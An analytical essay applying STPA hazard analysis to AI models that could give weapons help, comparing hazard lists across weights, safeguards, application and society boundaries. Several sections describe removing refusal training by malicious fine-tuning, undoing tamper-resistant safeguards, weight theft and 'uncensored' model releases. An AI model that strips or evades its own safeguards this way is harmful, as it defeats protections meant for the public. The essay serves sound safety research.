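# How AI hazard lists change with the system boundary: model weights, safeguards, application and society

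## Hazards, losses and system boundaries

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies, ideally before anyone is hurt, which conditions of a system could cause harm and who can prevent them. Analysts start by deciding which outcomes are unacceptable and where the system ends. The system boundary determines much of the hazard list, because engineers can prevent only what they can control.

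An analyst can draw the boundary of an AI system in several places. The narrowest boundary contains only the model weights, the file of learned numbers that a chatbot runs on. A wider boundary adds the developer's protections against misuse, and the next adds the product that another firm may build on top. The widest also includes the product's users, the suppliers they buy from and the authorities who oversee both. Each boundary gives a different list of hazards for the same harm. The harm examined here is dangerous technical assistance, in which an AI gives a person working help toward a chemical or biological weapon.

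### Losses, hazards and the environment

The vocabulary comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method associated mainly with Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Older methods look for parts that may break and trace how one failure causes the next. STPA treats safety as a matter of control, so it also covers accidents in which every part did what its designers intended. According to Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, the aviation, defence and car industries use it widely. SAE International published a standard for it in March 2025, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), which fixes the terms and the steps. An analyst first states the purpose of the analysis, which includes defining the losses, system boundaries and hazards. The analyst then models who controls what, looks for control actions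 that could be unsafe, and works out how those actions might come about.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a polluted river, a leaked secret or a failed mission. To find the losses, the analyst asks stakeholders what they value and restates each answer as a loss. For example, if a stakeholder values electricity, the analyst lists "loss of power generation". A loss should not name a broken part or a human error, because those are causes. It may depend on things that the designer does not control.

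The same handbook defines a system as "a set of components that act together as a whole" toward a common goal. A system can contain smaller systems and be part of a larger one. The analyst draws the system boundary, which separates the system from its environment. A hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment.

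Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with a nuclear power plant. People may die if the plant releases radioactive material while the wind is blowing toward a nearby city. The engineers cannot control the wind and may have had no say in how close the city is, but they can control the release. The release is therefore the hazard, and the wind and the city are part of the environment.

The handbook sets three criteria for a hazard:

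1. It is a state or condition of the system as a whole, and neither a fault in one component nor a state of the environment.
2. In some worst-case environment it will lead to a loss.
3. It is a state to prevent, one that the system never needs to enter in order to do its job.

A condition can meet the second criterion even if a loss doesn't always follow. A toxic release is still a hazard when the wind carries it away from people. The third criterion excludes conditions the system needs in order to do its job. An aircraft in flight arguably meets the other two criteria, since a bad enough environment will bring it down, but aircraft exist to fly. The hazard list therefore leaves out "aircraft in flight" and instead includes two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation.

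To keep analysts to these criteria, Leveson and Thomas supply a template:

*hazard = system + unsafe condition + link to losses*

In their example, the system is "aircraft" and the unsafe condition is "violate minimum separation standards in flight". This hazard is linked to loss of life, damage to the aircraft, loss of the mission and loss of customer satisfaction. Reversing the condition gives the safety constraint that aircraft must keep the minimum separation. A further constraint requires that, if the hazard occurs anyway, someone or something detect the violation and act to prevent a collision.

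Some of their practical advice matters for AI. A hazard should not contain the word "unsafe", because it should specify what "unsafe" means. A list of more than about seven to ten hazards probably contains needless detail. A hazard is also different from a failure. For example, a pilot in full control of a sound aircraft can fly it into a hillside. Similarly, a language model that correctly explains a dangerous procedure has not malfunctioned, so a search for malfunctions would miss this case.

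### Why the boundary decides the hazard

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, puts the relation between the terms in one line:

*hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident (loss)*

Once the stakeholders have named their losses, those losses stay fixed. The system boundary determines which of the conditions leading to a loss count as hazards and which count as part of the environment. Pilots may loosely call a mountain in the flight path a hazard. For Leveson, the mountain is part of the environment, and the hazard is an aircraft flying too close to it, which a designer or pilot can prevent.

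Leveson acknowledges that the choice of boundary is arbitrary. A system is an abstraction, and the person who defines it can end it anywhere. She advises drawing the boundary to include the conditions related to the accident over which the system's designer has some control.

Leveson's main example is a chemical plant. Suppose the loss is death or injury among people living nearby. The plant's designer can't control many of the conditions that lead to it, such as the speed and direction of the wind, where people live, and how well the community has prepared for an emergency. Some of these conditions also change over time. A company may build its plant far from any town, and people may then move closer because the land is cheap or because they work there. For the designer, Leveson therefore draws the system boundary at the plant and defines the hazard as an uncontrolled release of chemicals,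 rather than as the deaths or injuries themselves.

A wider system boundary brings in more hazards and more ways to prevent them. Local government can use zoning to decide where chemical plants may stand and who may build next to them, and it can plan evacuation and medical treatment. The plant's designer is still responsible for preventing a chemical release and for giving emergency planners the information they need. Several parties may share one hazard. A regulator and a designer both worry about features of the plant that could let chemicals out, though the regulator's role may be limited to approvals and inspections. Leveson thinks engineers should look at the larger system first, because a hazard that is hard to control in one component may be easy to control in another.

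The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands shows how much the narrower system boundary can leave out. In Leveson's account, operators were restarting a reactor when unforeseen reactions produced gas. An automatic device closed to keep liquid out of the flare system, but this also trapped the gas, and the pressure burst the reactor. The protective devices had worked as designed. Her analysis extends beyond the reactor's physical controls to the operators, Shell's managers and government inspectors, who mainly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper because they lacked resources.

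Leveson gives hazard lists for two systems meant to prevent aircraft collisions, which allows a closer comparison. The systems are the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a device that most commercial aircraft must carry, and ground-based air traffic control.

| Subject of the hazard | TCAS | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Separation in the air | TCAS causes or contributes to a near midair collision | Controlled aircraft come too close to each other; a controlled aircraft and an intruder come too close |
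| Terrain and obstacles | TCAS contributes to a controlled manoeuvre into the ground | An aircraft in flight comes too close to a fixed obstacle |
| Control of the aircraft | TCAS contributes to the pilot losing control | Loss of controlled flight or of the airframe's integrity |
| Other safety systems | TCAS interferes with other aircraft systems, with ground control's equipment, or with a controller's safety advisory | None listed |
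| Weather and airspace | None listed | An aircraft enters dangerous weather; an aircraft enters restricted airspace without permission |
| Movement on the ground | None listed | An aircraft nears or hits an object or leaves the paved area; an aircraft enters a runway without clearance |

Loss of separation comes first on both lists, but the wording differs. Air traffic control is responsible for the distance between aircraft, while the designers of TCAS are responsible for what their device contributes to a loss of separation. The TCAS list omits runways. The row on other safety systems is more informative. Engineers add TCAS to make flying safer, but it also creates new hazards, such as interference with air traffic controllers, who are also trying to keep aircraft apart. Anyone who adds a protective layer to an AI model should expect it to create new hazards too.

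Leveson holds that nobody can find a system's hazards by studying its components one at a time. Her example is an automatic door, whose safety constraints depend on where it is installed. Considered alone, the door must not close on a person. In a building, it must also open when people need to escape a fire. On a train, it must stay shut between stations, but passengers may need to get out there in an emergency, so these two constraints conflict.

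### A definition without control

Many safety standards start from a different definition. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is guidance for people who draft safety standards, and ISO/IEC confirmed this edition in July 2025. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

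The definition is short and fits almost any product, but it doesn't refer to a system, a boundary or anyone in control. At the chemical plant, the substance in the tank, a weak valve, the wind and a careless planning decision could all count as potential sources of harm. An analyst could list them together without noticing that the plant's designers and operators are responsible for the tank and the valve, local government is responsible for the planning decision, and nobody controls the wind. Leveson objects that nearly every state of a system has the potential to do harm. An aeroplane in flight would count as a hazard, for example, but the designers of air traffic control can't keep aeroplanes on the ground.

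Guide 51's procedure for handling risk is stronger than its definition of a hazard. ISO/IEC put removing hazards by design ahead of guards, and guards ahead of warnings. They require drafters to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but could readily predict from human behaviour. They also ask whether the drafting committee or the manufacturer is to assess the risk. The procedure therefore addresses responsibility, but a hazard can still be listed without saying who is responsible for it.

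Writers on AI have taken up this broader usage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the Guide 51 definitions to the most capable AI models and treats a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a hazardous event. It also calls for controls during development, during deployment and afterwards. But "the model has biological capabilities" would be a poor entry on an STPA list, because it names no unsafe condition and may describe a state the model must be in to help a vaccine researcher, much as an aircraft must be in the air to carry passengers.

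### One harm, two losses

Drawing on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that general-purpose AI could already give detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons. In one study they cite, a model did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. It was less clear how much these capabilities raised the actual danger. Some experts argued that novices still faced serious barriers in acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out difficult procedures. If an analyst extends the system boundary from the model to include the suppliers, those barriers become part of the system rather than its environment, and somebody has to maintain them.

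Two losses follow from this harm, and they stay the same wherever the boundary goes:

- **L-1:** deaths or injuries from an attack.
- **L-2:** legitimate research, teaching or defensive work lost because help is refused.

L-2 is included because L-1 alone is too easy to satisfy. A model that refused every question about biology would satisfy it, and so would having no model, just as grounding every aircraft would end midair collisions. Bengio and colleagues note that some of the capabilities open to misuse also serve medical research, which makes it difficult to restrict misuse without hampering research. The designers of the train door face a similar conflict and cannot resolve it by dropping one of the constraints.

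### The four boundaries and the parties

The narrowest boundary contains the model weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They set how strongly each node in the model's network affects the next, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, alter it or pass it on. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them for download, which makes the model "open-weight". According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot undo the release.

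The next boundary adds the model developer's safeguards against misuse. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts for signs of abuse. This boundary partly overlaps with the first because refusal training changes the weights. Its effects therefore travel with every copy of the model, while filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers.

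The third boundary encloses the deployed application, a product built on a model, with its own instructions, documents, tools, users and records. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components. OpenAI makes both, but companies often build products, such as customer service chatbots, on another company's model.

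The widest boundary includes the sociotechnical system, which is the application and the people, firms, suppliers and authorities that influence the consequences of its use.

| Boundary | Inside the system | In the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers, including the effects of refusal training | Filters, monitoring, products, users, suppliers, authorities |
| Model with its safeguards | The weights, filters and account monitoring | The product's tools and documents, its users, suppliers, authorities |
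| Deployed application | All of the above, with the product's instructions, documents, tools, users and records | What users do away from the product, suppliers, authorities |
| Wider society | The application, its users, suppliers and authorities | What none of them controls, such as the weather |

Five parties act within these boundaries, and each controls different states of the system. The model developer trains the model and adds the safeguards. The application builder makes and runs the product. The user may be a toxicologist, a student or someone planning an attack. Suppliers sell the materials and equipment needed to act on technical help. Authorities make the rules, inspect, investigate and organise the response to an attack. One firm can be both model developer and application builder, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

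Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice of boundary in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which applies STPA to a generic AI company whose staff use AI agents to write code. They drew the system boundary at the edge of the organisation and treated society as a higher-level stakeholder with its own losses, including loss of life. They argue that mixing the two levels would blur the boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on. They add that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly identify different hazards.

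Leveson and Thomas's warning applies more to hazards than to losses. They allow a loss to involve conditions that the designer does not control, so L-1 can head a hazard list for the weights even though weights alone do not injure anyone. A hazard, however, has to describe the system inside the boundary. "A supplier ships a regulated material without checking the buyer" may be a valid hazard for the wider society, but on a list for the weights it would give the model developer a task that only the supplier can carry out.

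## How to restate a hazard when the boundary moves

An analyst who moves the boundary also has to rewrite the hazard. A firm that runs an application can use the entry "The safeguards fail for an anonymous user", but on a list for the weights, that entry would describe only the environment.

### The procedure

Five steps produce the new wording:

1. Fix the loss. Here it is L-1, deaths or injuries from an attack.
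2. List the state variables on the path to that loss. A state variable is a feature of the world that can take different values, such as whether an attacker can obtain the materials.
3. Mark the variables that lie inside the boundary.
4. Assume that the other variables take the worst values they plausibly could.
5. Write the hazard using the inside variables only.

The list comes before the boundary because an analyst who starts from the boundary may list only what lies inside it, leaving nothing outside to assume the worst about. Leveson allows a hazard to be either an event, such as a release of chemicals, or a condition, such as chemicals in the air, as long as the analyst uses only one of the two. The procedure uses conditions because an analyst can list and count them.

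Most of the judgement goes into deciding what is plausible. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary for safety engineers, calls a state "reachable" if it can plausibly occur, even if it probably won't. In her chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson gives the example of two aircraft that have come too close together. The pilots may see each other and turn away, but the analyst still has to allow for poor visibility, an inattentive crew and an angle of approach that hides the other aircraft, so the loss of separation counts as a hazard.

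Assuming the worst is less pessimistic for a deliberate attack than for an accident, because an attacker looks for weak safeguards and careless suppliers, while the wind blows towards a city only by chance. STPA can cover deliberate attacks because it treats intentional and unintentional causes of loss alike, as Leveson notes in her 2026 paper.

### The rule in symbols

A joint state gives one value to every variable on the list. Let *L* be the set of joint states that produce the loss. At boundary *k*, each joint state splits into an inside part, *s*, and an outside part, *e*. Let *W*ₖ be the set of outside parts, or environments, that the analyst allows. The hazard set is then:

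*H*ₖ = { *s* : (*s*, *e*) ∈ *L* for at least one *e* ∈ *W*ₖ }

In words, a state inside the system boundary is hazardous if it leads to a loss in at least one allowed environment. The set notation expresses the STPA definition, which *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a guide to hazard analysis for AI, also applies to systems built on machine learning.

Suppose the analyst widens the boundary to include one more variable, *v*. An inside state is now a pair (*s*, *v*), and a smaller environment, *e*′, remains outside. If (*s*, *v*) is hazardous, some allowed *e*′ puts (*s*, *v*, *e*′) in *L*. At the narrower boundary, *v* and *e*′ together form an environment for *s*, and that environment puts the same full state in *L*, so *s* was already hazardous. Widening the boundary therefore never turns a safe state into a hazardous one.

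The hazardous share of the inside states therefore cannot rise. If *v* has two values, widening the boundary to include it doubles the number of inside states and at most doubles the number of hazardous ones. An analyst who cannot see *v* has to assume the worst about it, and being able to see it shows that some combinations are harmless.

The proof's one condition is that the analyst at the narrower boundary allowed every environment that the wider analysis uses. If that analyst ruled out a value of *v* that the wider analysis includes, new hazards can appear.

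This result is consistent with Leveson's remark that a wider boundary brings in more hazards, because she is talking about their number, which can grow while their share of the states shrinks. A wider system may also have losses and variables that nobody had listed for the narrower one.

### Five variables at four boundaries

A small example shows the rule at work. It has five variables with two values each, and so 32 joint states.

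| Variable | Values | Narrowest boundary that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Low, high | Model weights |
| Custody of the weights | Held, released | Model weights |
| Safeguards | Hold, fail | Model with its safeguards |
| Access | Vetted, anonymous | Deployed application |
| Materials | Blocked, obtainable | Wider society |

The loss occurs under this condition:

*high capability AND obtainable materials AND (released weights OR (failed safeguards AND an anonymous user))*

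Once the weights are released, the hazard no longer depends on the safeguards or access variables, because anyone with a copy can run the model outside the developer's filters and accounts. The example also simplifies heavily, since real capability comes in degrees and real safeguards work against only some requests.

When the boundary encloses only the model weights, the analyst sees only capability (low or high) and custody (held or released), which gives four possible states inside the boundary. The two low-capability states are safe because no environment can turn them into a loss. The two high-capability states are hazardous regardless of custody. If the weights are released, obtainable materials are enough to cause a loss. If they are held, the analyst still has to allow for failed safeguards, an anonymous user and obtainable materials all at once.

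Moving the safeguards inside the boundary removes one combination from the hazard list. If a capable model's weights are secure and its safeguards work, no outside conditions can lead to the loss. That leaves three hazardous states out of eight. At the application boundary, the analyst can also see who the user is, so a safeguard failure with a vetted user is no longer hazardous if the weights are secure. That leaves five hazardous states out of 16. The society boundary also includes the materials. Every state in which they are blocked is safe, so five of the 32 states are hazardous.

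| Boundary | Hazardous inside states | Joint states these cover, out of 32 | The hazard in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 of 4 | 16 | Capability is high |
| Model with its safeguards | 3 of 8 | 12 | Capability is high, and the weights are released or the safeguards fail |
| Deployed application | 5 of 16 | 10 | Capability is high, and the weights are released or the safeguards fail for an anonymous user |
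| Wider society | 5 of 32 | 5 | The same as at the application, with materials obtainable |

The number of hazardous states rises from two to three to five, then stays at five, while their share of all states falls from a half to less than a sixth. At the widest boundary, the example has no variables left outside, so the hazard set is *L* itself. A real analysis would still have an environment outside that boundary, such as the weather on the day of an attack.

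Widening the boundary also adds ways to avoid the hazard. When the system is only the model weights, the only way is to keep capability low. When it includes the safeguards, a developer can keep a capable model in a safe state by not releasing the weights and by maintaining the safeguards. At the application boundary, the builder can add vetting, and at the society boundary, suppliers can add checks on materials.

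### What the counts leave out

These counts of states don't measure probability. Five out of 32 would be the chance of a loss only if every variable were an independent coin toss. If each dangerous value had an independent chance of one in ten, the chance of a loss would be about one in 900. Independence is doubtful here, because an attacker who finds one route closed will try another.

The counts also leave out time. In a critique of the definitions in Leveson's earlier work, Ladkin (1998) described a universe of three objects, *x*, *y* and *z*, each of which moves one step at a time from 1 to 2 to 3. The system consists of *x* and *y*, and *z* is the environment. The loss occurs when *x* is at 1, *y* is at 2 and *z* is at 3. At the start, *x* and *y* are both at 1, *z* is equally likely to be at 1, 2 or 3, and each possible next move is equally likely.

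The only hazardous system state has *x* at 1 and *y* at 2, which matches the rule above. But if *z* has already reached 3, a single step in *y* from 1 to 2 causes the loss immediately, without the system first being in a hazardous state. Ladkin calculated a total chance of loss of 49/162, or about 30%, and on his figures about four-fifths of that comes from losses that happen this way.

An analyst of an AI system therefore shouldn't count on an interval between a hazard and its consequences. If the safeguards fail while an anonymous attacker is making a request, the attacker gets the answer immediately. Monitoring may detect the failure a minute later and close the account, but the attacker will already have the answer.

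Another of Ladkin's complaints is mistaken. He found that the system enters the hazardous state with probability 7/27 and suffers a loss by way of it with probability 5/81. If risk is the probability of the hazard multiplied by the probability that the hazard leads to a loss, then the latter must be 5/21. Ladkin rejected this figure because no path through his universe can have a probability with 21 in the denominator. But 5/21 is a weighted average over two positions of *z*, one with a 1/3 chance of loss and the other with a 1/9 chance, so it need not match the probability of any path. The multiplication works, and it shows that how dangerous a hazard is depends on the environment in which it arises.

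### If the materials were always blocked

If nobody planning an attack can ever obtain the materials, no allowed environment can complete a loss, because every member of *L* requires obtainable materials. The hazard set is then empty at all four boundaries, even if the model is highly capable, its weights are public and its safeguards are broken.

The blank list follows from the definition. According to *An STPA Primer*, an analyst need not consider a state that would not lead to a loss under any worst-case conditions, inside or outside the boundary. The model is the same in both runs, so the difference in results comes entirely from the assumption about the environment.

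The result is worse if analysts make different assumptions. Suppose the analysts at the three narrower boundaries assume the materials are always blocked, while the analyst of the wider society considers both the blocked and unblocked cases. The hazard counts are then zero, zero, zero and five. Widening the boundary has added hazards because the narrower analyses left out the unblocked case and the widest one included it. The three parties with empty lists are also depending on the work of suppliers who may never have heard of them.

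The explosion at Moerdijk began with an assumption of this kind. By Leveson's account, scientists had shown that the catalyst in the reactor did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that operators used to warm it. The composition of the catalyst later changed, and nobody repeated the tests. Designers and operators still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible, although similar incidents had occurred at other Shell sites. Leveson recommends recording such assumptions during the hazard analysis and then watching for changes that would make them false. An analyst who writes "materials blocked" should also record who blocks them and how anyone would find out if the blocking stopped.

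### When the hazard is what the system is for

When the system is only the model weights, the rule turns the hazard into "capability is high". This conflicts with the requirement that a hazard must not be a state the system needs to do its job, which is why "aircraft in flight" does not belong on a hazard list.

The formula can't distinguish the states the system needs from other states. *Definitions and Terminology* considers a very similar definition, under which a system state is a hazard if some reachable state of the environment would make it a sufficient cause of an accident. That definition would count an airliner's routine flight as a hazard, since a strong enough storm could bring the plane down. The glossary leaves fixing this to further research. In practice, the analyst has to go through the hazard set and remove the states the system needs.

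For the weights, the outcome depends on how the developer describes the job. A developer that runs its model only on its own servers needs the state in which capability is high and the weights are held. Striking out that state leaves the release of a capable model, which is a sensible hazard. A developer whose purpose is to publish capable models needs both of the hazardous states, so striking them out leaves the list empty, even though the attack is just as possible.

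A better remedy is to add a variable that separates dangerous use from normal use, as the distance between aircraft does in air traffic control. Ladkin makes a similar point about takeoff, which is not normally a hazard for flying into terrain but becomes one when the aircraft cannot climb steeply enough to clear what lies ahead. Regulations require the pilot to check this before taking off. The corresponding AI hazard would be "capability is high and the safeguards fail", a state that no developer needs. This hazard cannot go on a list for the weights alone, because an analyst who examines only the weights cannot see whether the safeguards are working.

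### The train door

The same problem arises with the automatic door on a train. Leveson starts from the hazards of the whole train to find out what the door might do wrong. Closing doors may hit someone, a passenger may fall from a moving train or from a stationary one that is not aligned with the platform, and people may be unable to escape from a dangerous compartment.

She then traces these back to six things the door might do:

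- be open when the train starts
- open while the train is moving
- open when it is out of line with the platform
- close while someone is in the doorway
- fail to reopen after closing on an obstruction, or fail to close again afterwards
- stay shut when passengers need to get out between stations

The analysis has to start from the train because the train's motion and position appear throughout this list, and neither is a property of the door. An engineer who lists only the door's own variables will leave them out. Assuming the worst does not fix this, because the engineer can do so only for variables already listed.

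The door also can't be set to both stay shut away from a platform and let passengers out there in an emergency. The train's designers have more options, because they can have the train brake and let passengers move to the next carriage while it slows.

L-1 and L-2 conflict in the same way. L-2, the loss of legitimate work, depends on at least one more variable, whether the person asking has a legitimate purpose. If the boundary contains only the model and its safeguards, that variable lies outside it, and the analyst has to assume the worst case for each loss. Answering is then hazardous for L-1, because the user could be an attacker, and refusing is hazardous for L-2, because the user could be a toxicologist with an urgent question. If the boundary also includes reliable information about the user, the response can depend on who is asking, and the conflict eases.

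### Can a designer define hazards away?

Because the choice of boundary is arbitrary, a designer might draw it wherever the hazard list is shortest. Ladkin instead assumes, in line with Leveson's advice, that engineers place the boundary according to what they can control. This is good practice, but a designer who wants to hide hazards might not follow it.

The formula is more reassuring, because it implies that every boundary has at least one hazard as long as a loss is possible and the analyst excludes no environment. Any boundary splits a joint state that produces the loss into an inside part and an outside part, which is an environment. If the analyst allows that environment, the inside part is hazardous by definition. Moving the boundary inwards makes matters worse for the designer. In the five-variable example, it raises the share of states that are hazardous from five in 32 to a half.

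A designer can't empty the hazard list just by moving the boundary. Assuming that the materials are always blocked would empty it, and declaring that a dangerous state is part of the system's job might too. A reviewer can find and challenge both claims if the analyst has written them down. Leaving a variable off the list is harder to catch, because the document contains no claim about it to challenge.

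A designer can also shift the burden of prevention to others by widening the boundary. A capable model leads to an attack only if someone can obtain materials, so a developer could argue that suppliers should act first. The formula can be used to identify dangerous combinations, but not to decide who should prevent them.

Leveson's advice to analyse the larger system first also answers the objection, because designers are then responsible for meeting requirements set at the level above. In her example, engineers might control a hazard in launching a spacecraft through the spacecraft, the launch site, the launch procedures, the launch control system or some combination of these. If they consider only the spacecraft, they may accept costly compromises in its design when a change of procedure would have solved the problem. Once the engineers have divided the work of controlling the hazard, the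 spacecraft's designers remain responsible for their share even if they redraw the boundary around the spacecraft.

This works well where one organisation directs the whole undertaking, as a space agency may do with a launch, but less well where several independent firms share the system. *An STPA Primer* cites the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, where the safety controls spanned several companies. Nobody had divided the responsibilities clearly, some had no owner, and the companies blamed one another afterwards. Model developers, application builders and suppliers of laboratory materials are also separate firms, and no chief engineer has the authority to carry out the larger analysis and set requirements for them all.

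## The hazard at the model weights

When only the weights are inside the boundary, the five-variable example gives the hazard as "capability is high". A usable hazard list also has to specify what the model is capable of and who holds a copy of it. It has two entries:

- **W-1:** the weights can be made to give a novice working help toward a weapon [L-1].
- **W-2:** a party the developer cannot constrain holds a copy of such weights [L-1].

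W-2 is a special case of W-1, but it needs its own entry because preventing it takes different work and, as in the five-variable example, it requires fewer outside conditions to cause a loss.

W-1 also mostly avoids a problem with "capability is high", which is that many developers need a highly capable model. Few products need a model that can guide a beginner to a weapon. A model built for virologists may be an exception, since the laboratory advice that helps them could also help a beginner. The developer of such a model cannot remove W-1 without giving up the product, and has to rely on controls outside the weights.

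The words "can be made to" matter most in W-1. A test of the published model shows how it usually responds, but W-1 concerns what a determined person could get it to do by prompting it, adding tools or training it further. Evaluators call this elicitation.

### Why refusals do not count

Refusal training changes the weights, so its effects lie inside the boundary. But anyone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away, and the analyst has to assume that someone hostile with a copy will do so.

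In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect of further training on the company's open-weight gpt-oss models before their release. Further training brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0%, with little loss of general ability. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. An evaluator who tested only the release version would have missed this ability.

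A developer that publishes weights cannot rely on filters either. An attacker can discard any software around the weights, so a safeguard has to be in the weights themselves, as the forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out. Developers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

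Refusals protect better when the weights stay on the developer's servers, where outsiders cannot freely retrain them. That added protection depends on the hosted service, so it belongs to the next boundary, safeguards.

### What the developer controls

The developer makes four kinds of decision that affect these hazards, and each leaves something outside its control.

| The developer decides | Hazard | What it does not control |
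|---|---|---|
| What goes into the training data | W-1 | What the model learns from the data, and what a later holder adds |
| How to train the model | W-1 | Whether the effects survive someone else's further training |
| How well to guard the weights | W-2 | The skill and resources of thieves |
| Whether to release the weights | W-2 | What other people do with their copies |

Developers choose a language model's data and design, but they have limited control over what the model learns. They can't set how much virology it learns, for example, the way an engineer can specify the pressure at which a relief valve opens. *From Silos to Systems*, by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, lists opaque models and uncertain capabilities among the reasons analysts must adapt STPA for AI.

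Two results show that this control is imprecise. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that it did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that did not have this reduction. The comparison is rough because the models may differ in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false information about biological threats to the training data, expecting them to suppress the real knowledge, but this often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the tests.

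Developers have firmer control over release. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, ranging from models that no outsider can use, to models published with their data and code. At an intermediate level, customers can train a model further on the developer's servers without receiving a copy, and the developer can still withdraw the service. W-2 applies only once anyone can download capable weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

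Theft can also cause W-2. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although they mention other security breaches at leading AI companies. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. They cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some security improvements could come quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Closed models are more capable on average than open ones, so a theft could put a more dangerous model in hostile hands than a typical open release would.

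### Worst-case fine-tuning

To test whether W-1 holds, an evaluator has to do what an attacker might do. Wallace and colleagues call their version malicious fine-tuning (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as capable in biology as they could.

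They were looking for the level that OpenAI calls "High", at which a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what other sources offer, to create known biological threats. This extra help is called uplift. The "High" level is close to W-1, but W-1 also covers chemical weapons and does not require the help to exceed what other sources offer.

The team could not measure uplift directly, so it used tests of related skills, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

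OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

This evidence is much better than a refusal rate, but it can't rule out W-1. Evaluators who elicit working help have shown that W-1 holds, but if they fail, a better attempt might still succeed. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have fallen short, including small training sets and simple tools. They also think that restoring the documents removed from the original training data might raise the model's scores further. The comparison also depends on the earlier judgement that o3 was below High.

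The person who uses altered weights need not be the one who altered them. Few attackers have OpenAI's expertise or a budget of millions, and a novice has neither, but a novice could download the result of an expert's work. Other people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models.

### Comparing a release with what already exists

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It found that, on most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. OpenAI was judging marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

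Marginal risk can help a developer decide whether to publish, but it does not remove W-1 or W-2 from the hazard list. If ten developers have released weights that can help a novice build a weapon, an eleventh set with the same ability is still hazardous. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon give the example that a company repairing a roof can put up fences there but not on the neighbour's roof. A model developer likewise controls only its own weights.

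Many small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. Bengio and colleagues warn that this can happen even if every release looks acceptable on its own. Wallace and colleagues make the same point and recommend that developers of open-weight models consider absolute risk as well as the increase from each release.

### Filtering the training data

Fine-tuning can remove a refusal, but it should be less effective at bringing out knowledge that a model never acquired. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one model on the full data and others on data from which they had removed documents that appeared relevant to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training phase and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing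 needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse when tested on these topics, and on one version of the test they did no better than guessing. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with protections added after the original training.

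However, each run of the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, far fewer resources than Wallace and colleagues assumed. The result shows that filtering can defeat a modest attempt at fine-tuning, but leaves open what an attacker with far more resources could do.

The test also measured something narrower than W-1. It consisted of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to biological threats, and did not measure whether a model could guide someone through practical work. The original question set was flawed even as a test of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used subsets that were harder to answer with such shortcuts.

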